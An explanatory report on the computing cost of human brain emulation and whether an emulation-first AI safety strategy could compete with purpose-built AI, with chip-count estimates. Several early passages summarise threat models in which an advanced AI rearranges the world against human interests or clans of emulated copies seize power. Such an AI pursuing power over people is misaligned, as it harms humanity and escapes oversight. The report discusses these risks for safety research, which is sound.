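# The compute cost of human brain emulation and whether emulation-first AI safety strategies can compete

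## Why some people would build human emulations before other advanced AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular person's brain as a computer program. If it worked, the program would think and react much as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most complete models so far cover worms, fish larvae and fruit flies. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think human emulations should be built before, or instead of, any other AI powerful enough to transform the world, a plan called an emulation-first strategy. An emulation would start with a person's motives, and these people doubt that anyone can reliably give such motives to a machine by other means.

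An obvious practical weakness of the plan is its price, because an emulation seems to need far more computing power than an AI system that does the same work. Whether the strategy is worth pursuing depends on how much more computing power an emulation needs, and whether a developer could afford the difference while rivals build cheaper systems.

### What an emulation is

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", means scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Later writers have built on this definition, which comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

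*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent markers viewed under a microscope. The second is mapping the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The third capability is simulating the brain. Modellers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, tune them against the recordings, and run the whole network on a computer, ideally with a simulated body.

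The simplest equations treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. More detailed ones divide the cell into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. A model's fidelity is its level of biological detail and how closely it matches the original. Fidelity greatly affects how much computation the model needs.

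For humans, the three capabilities are at very different stages. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but the largest piece of human brain tissue that anyone has reconstructed in enough detail to show single synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping ever larger brains will become feasible, but that recording single cells across a whole mammalian brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to humans.

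Emulating a brain does not require anyone to understand thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulator needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. If so, researchers could build an emulator without ever learning why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson likens brain emulation to porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can write code that imitates the old machine, without knowing how the program works.

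An emulation differs from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom state the difference formally. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the internal states. This strict definition does not quite fit brains, because they probably contain chaotic dynamics, which make two runs from almost identical starting points drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.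 An emulation that passed this test would do something the person might have done, though not exactly what the person did.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the internal state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

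The safety argument for copying a kind and sensible person's brain is that the copy would produce its behaviour by the same internal process as the person. It should therefore keep the person's character in unfamiliar situations, at least as far as the person would. A program that only imitates such a person in ordinary conversation offers little assurance about what it will do in situations its training data never covered.

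By this definition, however, an emulation reproduces the brain's dynamics "at a chosen level" of detail, and nobody knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question, because the importance of hormones, non-neuronal cells and signalling chemicals that act across whole brain regions is still poorly understood. They set a minimum standard for a model to count as an emulation but treat accuracy separately, so a model may qualify and still predict the brain badly.

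### What the cost is measured against, and in what units

The alternative to an emulation is purpose-built AI, which engineers design and train without copying a brain. Today they do this with machine learning, gradually adjusting the numbers in a large network until its outputs score well on a large amount of data. Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, compares such systems to aeroplanes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. An aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping wings, and a language model finishes a sentence as a person would without having a brain's architecture.

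An emulation's overhead is its running cost divided by the alternative's running cost for the same cognitive work. An overhead of 100 means a developer with a fixed budget gets a hundredth as much cognitive work from emulations as from the alternative.

Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The H100 is a data-centre processor that AI companies have bought in very large numbers. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and its speed depends on the task. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, puts the chip's speed for brain simulation at 67 trillion FLOP/s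 (6.7 × 10¹³), at 32-bit precision. The chip is faster at machine learning because it has circuits, called tensor cores, for multiplying large tables of numbers. According to djbinder, brain simulation cannot use them. Emulations are therefore at a disadvantage partly because Nvidia designed the chip for a different kind of program.

Either speed or memory can determine how many chips a program needs. A program that needs 6.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 80 terabytes of fast memory would take 100 H100s for its arithmetic but 1,000 for its memory, so its owner would have to pay for 1,000. This matters for brain emulation because the computer must keep a record of every synapse in fast memory, even while most of them are idle.

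### The case for going first

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed as reasons to study human brain emulation its value to neuroscience, the economic effect of copyable workers, the possibility of back-up copies of people, and the help it might give with old problems in the philosophy of mind. They did not list AI safety, and their workshop had deliberately set social questions aside.

The safety argument took shape at about the same time among people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Anna Salamon set it out in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. In the abstract of a related talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general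 intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). A poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence that they were right, but it suggests the idea seemed natural in that circle.

Salamon argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that other kinds of advanced AI would be more dangerous than emulations. Once somebody has written an intelligent program, anyone with the hardware can copy it, run it faster than a brain, and set it to work on improving itself. In her view, a system that pursues goals with enough intelligence will rearrange the world to suit them, and most possible rearrangements would kill us. She calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" by comparison, because they have human values and people have long experience of what humans do. She did not claim that all of this experience is reassuring, and showed her audience a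 picture of marching soldiers as she made the point.

Salamon argued that because emulations would be more or less like humans, people could prepare for them before the technology existed. The abstract mentions using psychology to choose whom to emulate and designing institutions in which emulated people have good reasons to behave well. Because emulations are software, an operator could also test an emulated person in some role, restart them from a saved copy, and test them again until their conduct in that role was thoroughly predictable. Salamon compared this to a panopticon, a prison in which a single guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

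She saw a world of emulations as temporary. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the emulation stage ends either in AGI or in some stable halt to the research. Meanwhile, clans of copies from a single person might seize power, and competition among emulations might erode human values. The argument for building emulations first is that people would then face the later, more dangerous step to AGI from a better position. This is largely because emulations that ran faster than people could do much more thinking during a lead of a few years over rivals (the section "How much thinking a lead in time would buy" explains her calculation). Fast emulated researchers could also watch the AI systems they were building more closely. As computers improved, the researchers would speed up along with their experiments.

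One of Salamon's supporting arguments looks weak given how much compute emulation requires. She expected emulations to provide a lot of research thinking per unit of computing power, which would tempt AI designers towards deep theory and away from compute-heavy brute-force methods. That holds if emulated thinking takes little compute. But if a single emulated researcher needs thousands of chips, computing power is plentiful relative to thinking, and designers would be tempted to use brute-force methods instead.

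Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them also helps people who want to build brain-like AI without copying any person's brain.

### Objections from people who take the idea seriously

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) develops this last worry into a case against the strategy. He warns that a push for emulation may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain's organisation without copying any particular brain closely enough to emulate it. Such a system would be as untidy as a brain, with no guarantee that it had a person's values. He adds that even if emulation succeeded, a second transition would follow, from emulations to purpose-built AI, which he considers more powerful in the long run. Humanity would then have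 to survive two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

Daniel Eth, then a physicist at Yale, replied with a defence of the emulation-first view in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He agrees that neuromorphic AI is the worst option. He draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve against similarity to the brain. Safety falls as designs become messier, then rises steeply near a true copy, which would have compassion and other human values from the start. He thinks small errors in an emulation would do less harm than errors in purpose-built AI, because brains tolerate small disturbances, and he notes that psychology and psychiatry already have ways to screen for antisocial tendencies. He would prefer emulated people to manage the second transition, because if a team of unusually able and ethical emulations could not build AGI safely,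 biological humans would have even less chance.

Eth recognizes that economic pressure might undermine the selection of people to emulate. In the world of *The Age of Em*, where emulations are cheaper than human workers and do nearly all the work, employers copy whoever is most profitable, regardless of their ethics. Eth is somewhat reassured by Hanson's prediction that these workers would be patient, careful and perhaps better coordinated than people are now, but he worries that fiercer competition might push firms to skimp on safety. His scenario depends on emulations being affordable, but the paper does not estimate what one would cost to run.

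Shulman's papers also give reasons for both hope and concern about emulations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that groups of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group, could override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes that we can hope, but not assume, that the first widely used emulations would be mentally stable, loyal and humane.

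*Whole brain emulation*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists inherited human motives as a possible benefit and notes that emulation would probably give some warning of its arrival, since the brains of simple animals would be emulated first. It lists as drawbacks the spread of brain research into other AI, the two transitions, and the fact that people can be cruel and selfish. It concludes that governance of the technology could be important to study, and that speeding it up may or may not be good.

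Support for the strategy revived when many people began to expect AGI soon. The Foresight Institute, which organises workshops on emerging technologies, presents emulation as a route to "human-aligned software intelligence" that might reduce the risk from AGI if it arrived early enough. Sandberg chaired its 2023 workshop on emulation, where the researcher known as davidad presented a plan for a crash programme. Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI later debated the plan in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The dialogue's organiser thought the proposal "huge if true" and had found that few people knew of it.

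Schons, by contrast, has moved away from AI safety as his main reason for wanting emulations. He writes that he first studied them to limit the harm from advanced AI, hoping that models whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains would share human values. He is now "less certain", because AI has developed so quickly. He still wants emulations, but mainly as scientific instruments for neuroscience and mental-health research, and he thinks the first human emulation is likely within the next few decades.

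*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true human emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned AGI and a great help to humanity, but objects to the research needed to build one. It argues that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it, and that AI developers will use whatever works. The post also contends that using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data weakens a project's safety case, because the added abilities don't come from a human. If that is right, a cheap, imperfect emulation could lose the safety advantage that was the reason to build it.

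### The cost objection

These disputes would remain even if emulations cost nothing to run. The objection from cost is separate, and djbinder's memo states it most fully. The memo estimates that running one emulation at the speed of a living brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that emulated work would cost between a hundred and a million times as much as the alternatives, depending on the comparison.

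1. Developers can build human emulations in time to affect how advanced AI turns out. (The likely dates come up in "Whether anyone could keep paying the penalty under competition".)
2. Human motives make emulations safer than purpose-built AI. ("Replacing the brain model with a cheaper one, and whether human motives would survive" examines what happens to those motives when developers cut costs, and "Uses that need only a few emulations" covers doubts about whether emulated people would be trustworthy.)
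3. An emulation costs orders of magnitude more to run than purpose-built AI that does the same work. (The evidence is in "The compute needed to run one human emulation", "Ways to simulate the same brain model more cheaply" and "The overhead measured against human wages and against AI prices".)
4. Competition drives out the costlier system. ("Whether anyone could keep paying the penalty under competition" weighs this.)

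Therefore the strategy fails unless the overhead shrinks or something restrains the competition.

The strategy's supporters make the claims about timing and motives, and the objection assumes they are true for the sake of argument. Critics often don't accept these claims, and djbinder doubts both in the same memo. But anyone who rejects them doesn't need an argument about compute cost to reject the strategy.

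The claim about cost depends on when emulations arrive. If they came before any comparable AI, they would compete only with human workers, and their owners would compare running costs with salaries. Later emulations would compete with machines that may already cost much less than people. In a talk, Salamon described the first situation, with plenty of hardware already available when the software arrived. Bostrom noted in 2014 that emulation is less computationally efficient than AI can be, and thought this might be an advantage. If emulations need more hardware, a sudden population of them is less likely to appear on existing machines, and people may get a more gradual change that they can adapt to.

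The claim about competition is the loosest of the four. Competition drives costly systems out of ordinary commerce, where buyers care about the work and not about who does it. It might not drive them out of a government office or an AI laboratory's safety team, which could pay a great deal for the judgement of a few emulated people. A strategy that needs emulations to do most of the world's thinking can therefore tolerate much less overhead than one that needs a dozen of them for a year. According to djbinder, the most promising case is one in which governments agree to a global moratorium on further AI development that lasts long enough for emulations to arrive and be useful.

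## The compute needed to run one human emulation

A moderately detailed model of a human brain needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to run in real time, which about 209,000 H100s could supply. This estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, and more detail could raise the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. Memory speed also limits the simulation. The model would fit in the memory of about 34,000 H100s, but a straightforward program would need millions of them to read that memory fast enough.

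### Why the estimate depends on fidelity

A brain simulation advances in short steps of time. At each step the computer works out the new state of every part of the model from its old state and its inputs. The cost in FLOP/s is therefore

number of parts × operations per update × updates per second.

A more detailed emulation can need more compute. Splitting a neuron into compartments adds parts to update, and tracking the channels in its membrane adds equations to solve for each part. Simulating faster processes requires shorter time steps, so the computer must run more of them for each second of brain activity.

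Sandberg and Bostrom compare choosing how much detail to simulate in a brain to emulating an old computer. An emulator usually copies the bits in the machine's memory and ignores its electronics, because the bits determine what the machine computes. However, it may have to simulate the circuits to reproduce an analogue video effect. They add that an emulator could use different levels of detail in different parts of the same system. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding the right level for brains by collecting complete data on worms, fish larvae and fruit flies and testing which details a model can leave out.

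In their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. At the low end, a model simulates only the average activity of groups of neurons. Simulating every neuron, synapse and spike (the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal to each other) takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the high end, the model also tracks how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell.

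Fifteen H100s could do the arithmetic for the lowest compute estimate, while the highest would require about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ of them, or nearly two million for every person alive. The 2008 report's storage estimates vary almost as much, from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. Even the lowest, about 625 terabytes, would fill the fast memory of 7,800 H100s.

If an emulation has to track proteins, nobody could buy the hardware to run it, and an emulation-first strategy fails even without competition. The debate about overhead therefore concerns models that include nothing smaller than neurons and synapses. It rests on the unproven assumption that such a model would still behave like the person.

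### The 2025 estimate, step by step

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two scenarios of this kind. They designed the simpler one to capture only basic spiking. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, a version of the single-point neuron in which the summed input is a voltage that slowly leaks away. Each spike that reaches a synapse triggers a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve, regardless of the synapse's recent activity.

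The more detailed scenario splits each neuron into five compartments to represent some of the processing in the dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. In each compartment, the program solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes. When several spikes arrive in quick succession, a real synapse may run short of the chemical it releases and weaken, or it may briefly grow stronger. The program simulates both effects with the Tsodyks–Markram model, which uses a few variables per synapse.

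The program takes a step every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, the datasets behind their report, put the cost of one five-compartment neuron at 3.45 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. That is 345 operations per step, or 69 for each compartment. One synapse costs 8 × 10⁴ FLOP/s, or eight operations per step. For the 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses of a human brain, this gives:

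- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Updating synapses accounts for 98% of the total compute. Updating one synapse takes 1/43 as much arithmetic as updating one neuron, but the brain has about 2,000 synapses per neuron.

Because of this imbalance, the total is not very sensitive to the neuron model. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments. If compute grows in proportion to the number of compartments, neurons would need as much compute as synapses at about 230 compartments each. With 500 compartments, a hundredfold increase in neuron detail, the total would triple to about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, speculate that neurons will need most of the compute once modellers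 include learning and realistic dendrites. On the 2025 figures, dendrites alone would have this effect only if modelled in very fine detail.

An error in the number of synapses, by contrast, changes the total almost proportionally. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable counts for a whole brain are hard to obtain. Wang and Aimone use about a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which they call a conservative estimate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on software for simulating the human brain, gives the same number. With a quadrillion synapses, the detailed scenario would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nearly six times as much.

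Replacing the five-compartment neurons with single-voltage ones removes at most 2% of the compute, so any large reduction in the simpler scenario has to come from the synapses. Even with the simplest possible synapse, which needs one operation per step, the total would be 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the program still updated every synapse separately at every step. That is about an eighth of the total for the detailed scenario and close to the 2008 figure for a spiking network.

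Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives a much lower rule of thumb of one to ten million operations per second for a neuron together with its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is too low for a human brain model that updates every synapse at every step, because 2,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 steps per second already require 20 million updates per neuron per second. The rule is plausible for insects, which have fewer synapses per neuron, or for programs that skip idle synapses.

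Both 2025 scenarios leave out chemicals that act across whole brain regions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes in synapse strength, all of which a human emulation would probably need. Without those long-term changes, neither model could form a new memory. (The section "Replacing the brain model with a cheaper one, and whether human motives would survive" covers learning over hours and days.) Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither scenario is an upper bound.

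The estimates also cover only the compute needed to run a model, not the compute needed to fit its parameters to the recordings. Schons writes that a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which would make about 4 × 10¹⁵ for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think this fitting could take a lot of compute, but that the amount varies too much to estimate. A developer would have to do some of the fitting for each person but perhaps most of it only once, so it adds less to the compute for running an emulation than to the compute for creating the first one.

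### From FLOP/s to chips

The H100's tensor cores suit language models because nearly all the numbers in a language model's tables are used in the calculation, and the chip can fetch them in long unbroken runs. A table of the brain's wiring, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one, would have 7.4 × 10²¹ entries, and only about one in 43 million would hold a synapse. A tensor core processing this table would spend almost all its time multiplying by zero.

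Programmers instead store a list of the synapses that exist, and the chip's general-purpose circuits work through it, often fetching data from scattered places in memory. Each synapse also has its own changing state, which a single table multiplication doesn't update. Wang and Aimone add that the brain's wiring is dense locally and sparse globally, and that neurons come in many types. Graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100 work best when they apply the same operation to many similar items.

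Zanichelli and colleagues judge that running a human brain model would require a large cluster, though not one beyond frontier systems such as Colossus, which the AI company xAI first assembled from 100,000 H100s. They put that cluster's theoretical speed at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, seven times what the detailed scenario requires. But only the tensor cores can reach that speed. The general-purpose circuits of 100,000 H100s provide 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, about half the requirement, and about twice that speed with 16-bit numbers, which almost meets it. So on these circuits, the original Colossus could just about have supplied the arithmetic for one detailed emulation, if nothing else had slowed it down.

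Memory capacity is a separate limit. If the record for each synapse holds three changing quantities and the address of the receiving neuron, at four bytes each, it takes up 16 bytes, and the records for 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. They would fill the memory of 34,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes per chip.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is a much harder limit. An H100 reads about three terabytes per second, so it needs 27 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory. The simulation has to go through every synapse in 0.1 milliseconds. A chip could therefore keep up with only about 0.3 gigabytes of synapses, leaving the rest of its memory empty. Simulating the whole brain would then take about nine million H100s.

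| Limit | One emulation needs | One H100 provides | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | about 209,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | about 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 exabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | about 9 million |

The estimate of nine million H100s may be too high, because chips also have a small amount of much faster memory, and a clever program could reuse data while it is there. If that avoided nine out of ten reads from main memory, the emulation would still need about 900,000 H100s, more than four times as many as its arithmetic requires. The estimate also leaves out writing results back to memory, which would raise the number.

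Nearly all of this reading is wasted, because very few synapses receive a spike in any tenth of a millisecond. Event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, avoids most of the waste. The next section examines how much it saves. It reduces both arithmetic and reading but still has to store every synapse, so memory capacity becomes the binding limit on running cost. This is why the cost objection is based on 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, while a program that updates every synapse at every step would need at least several hundred thousand.

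Chips must also exchange spikes, because neurons on one chip have synapses on many others. In a simple design, all the chips wait for the exchange to finish before they start the next step. For real-time operation, the arithmetic, the reading and the exchange must all fit into 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found the connections between processors to be a key bottleneck in simulations of spiking networks. They also cite a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and communication delays to be key bottlenecks for every kind of neuron model it covered, especially when each neuron had many inputs.

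Better chips will ease these limits more slowly than their peak speeds rise. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. In their comparison, the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024 was about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but had only about 540 times as much memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes could hold the synapse records of the detailed scenario twice over, but its speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is an eighth of what the scenario needs. Supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million.

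Software may leave more room for improvement. Engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training across thousands of chips, while most computational neuroscientists still work with one GPU or a small cluster. Brain simulations probably fall short of what the chips can do partly because people have put little work into optimizing them.

### What researchers have run so far

According to Schons, a group led by the mathematician Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in Shanghai was the first to simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The group built the network from magnetic resonance scans of one co-author, which gave the amount of grey matter in each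 of about 24,000 small blocks of the brain (voxels) and the approximate strength of the pathways between them. The individual connections are random draws that match these averages.

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Those in the cortex have 1,000 inputs each on average, and those in the cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons, have 100. These averages imply only about 24 trillion connections, half the reported total. The team may have counted each connection twice because it acts on two types of receptor. Either total is well below the 170 trillion synapses in the 2025 scenarios. Lu and colleagues note that a real neuron may have up to 10,000 synapses.

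A simulation's real-time factor is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second of clock time. (Lu and colleagues use the inverse.) The Fudan model's real-time factor was 1/65 when its neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 1/79 at 15 times a second, and 1/119 at 30 times a second. The often-quoted figure of 1/120 is therefore the slowest case. Real cortical neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so 1/65 is the fairer comparison. At that speed, the model would take nearly three days to simulate an hour of brain activity.

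Most of the delay came from GPUs exchanging large numbers of spikes for each millisecond of brain time, and the uneven wiring gave some GPUs far more traffic than others. Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm to assign neurons to GPUs, which cut the heaviest traffic by up to about half. They also arranged the GPUs in groups. Each GPU sends spikes directly to others in its group and through a bridge to other groups, so the machine has fewer connections to manage.

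By a rough calculation, only a small part of the machine's computing power went into the model's equations. Wang and Aimone estimate that the simulation used about a tenth of an exascale machine, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A run 65 times slower than real time therefore had about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations available for each second of brain activity. Even if each of the 47.8 trillion synapses had needed eight operations per one-millisecond step, as in the detailed 2025 scenario, the synapses would have used about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 6% of those available. At least for software like this, the 2025 totals in FLOP/s would badly underestimate the size of the machine needed.

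Wang and Aimone are more optimistic. They reason that if a run with roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses used a tenth of an exascale machine, today's largest supercomputers are "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse. This is reasonable for fitting the model onto a machine, but it doesn't extend to running the model at the speed of a living brain. For medical research, they want simulations that run much faster than real time, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. They also expect the compute needed to rise steeply as modellers add learning, dendrites and the independent randomness of each synapse.

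Memory comparisons support the same reading. The 14,012 GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, as much as 2,800 H100s. That is less than five bytes per synapse, compared with 16 in the estimate above. Storing 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each would take twelve times as much memory.

According to Lu and colleagues, the Fudan model's omissions also include the delays with which signals arrive at synapses, many types of receptor and ion channel, and the changes in synaptic strength that underlie learning. The one-millisecond steps produced errors of around 5% in the neurons' voltages within one second of brain time, compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs.

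There is only thin evidence that the result resembles the scanned person's brain. The team tuned the model to functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. At rest, the simulated signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured ones, but these were the signals used for tuning. The team then had the same person rate pictures in the scanner, and fed the model a signal derived from activity in the person's visual cortex. The average correlation fell to 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the person's real ratings over 30 trials.

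These tests could not detect most of the ways in which a model might fail as an emulation. An average voxel contains about 3.6 million of the model's neurons, and the scanner records only their combined effect. To avoid tuning the full model directly, Lu and colleagues tuned the parameters on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks gave highly consistent signals. Functional MRI therefore cannot distinguish the full network from one 430 times smaller, so a good match is no evidence that the model's neurons are doing what the person's neurons do.

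Other simulations cover part of a brain, or a smaller brain. Schons mentions a 2021 Japanese model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. More detailed models of mammalian brains are far smaller. A 2020 model of part of the mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 neurons, with connection parameters inferred from several sets of recordings. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, published a model of part of a rat brain with 4.2 million neurons. The best-known model to use the measured wiring of a whole adult brain is of the fruit fly, and has just over 127,000 neurons. It uses simple neurons like those in the Fudan network and fits easily on a single modern GPU.

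## Ways to simulate the same brain model more cheaply

Most of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the detailed 2025 scenario goes to inactive synapses. A program that skipped them, stored numbers with fewer digits and dropped the weakest synapses could run much the same model on far fewer chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* relies on these reductions for its range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour.

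Recomputing the steps supports the estimate's order of magnitude, but its central figure is somewhat low and depends on deleting about two-fifths of the person's synapses. Without the deletion, the same method gives 44,000 to 55,000 H100s.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Each synapse in the detailed scenario has three quantities that change over time: how much transmitter it has ready, what share of that the next spike will release, and how much current still flows from earlier spikes. A clock-driven program updates all three 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average. At one spike a second, 9,999 of every 10,000 updates only move the three quantities back towards their resting values.

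That drift follows a simple formula. Between spikes, a quantity x approaches its resting value x₀ exponentially, so after a time t

x(t) = x₀ + (x(0) − x₀) · e^(−t/τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how fast the quantity recovers. Suppose τ is 200 milliseconds and a spike leaves the transmitter store 0.5 below its resting level. After 400 milliseconds the store is 0.5 × e⁻², or about 0.07, below it. A clock-driven program takes 4,000 small steps to reach that number. An event-driven program notes when the last spike came, does nothing until the next one, and then works out the answer in a single calculation.

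djbinder counts about 100 operations in that calculation, 75 of them for the three exponentials. The rest apply the new spike's effect, pass the current to the receiving neuron and do the bookkeeping. At one spike a second, the work per synapse falls 800-fold, from 80,000 operations a second to 100. At three spikes a second, it falls about 270-fold.

The method doesn't change the model. Because the formula is exact for these synapses, it follows the equations, if anything, more closely than stepping through them does. NEST, a simulator many neuroscientists use, already has a synapse type that works this way.

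### Why the whole simulation gains less

The program has to solve the neuron equations at every step, even when it doesn't need to update the synapses, because the voltage in each of a neuron's five compartments keeps changing between spikes and some channels in the dendrites respond to that voltage.

| Arithmetic at one spike a second | Clock-driven (FLOP/s) | Event-driven (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
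| Synapses | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 1.39 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The total arithmetic falls 44-fold. Neurons' share of it rises from 2% to 95%, so further savings on synapses could raise the gain to 47-fold at most. The 100 operations per spike were counted by hand, with no published figure to check them against, but if the true number were three times as high, the total would rise by only a tenth.

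djbinder puts the gain in practice at 10 to 50 times. The top of that range lies just above the 47-fold ceiling for this model. The bottom reflects delays that don't show up in a count of operations. When a neuron fires, the program has to find about 2,000 synapses and add to running totals scattered across memory, which GPUs do slowly. In a benchmark of Brian2CUDA, software that runs brain models on a GPU, the speed advantage was about three times smaller for event-driven synapses than for clock-driven ones. Sending spikes between chips could cost another factor of two to five, and published benchmarks of this kind cover single GPUs only.

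With these penalties, the table gives a gain of 31 to 35 times at one spike a second, assuming a communication penalty of two or three times. At three spikes a second, the gain is 18 to 23 times. It falls to the bottom of the range, roughly nine times, at five spikes a second with the worst communication penalty. djbinder considers the lower end easier to defend than the upper, and the firing rate is one reason to agree. The relevant firing rate is an average over synapses, and neurons in the cortex fire more often and have far more synapses than those in the cerebellum, so the cortex raises the average by more than its share of neurons suggests.

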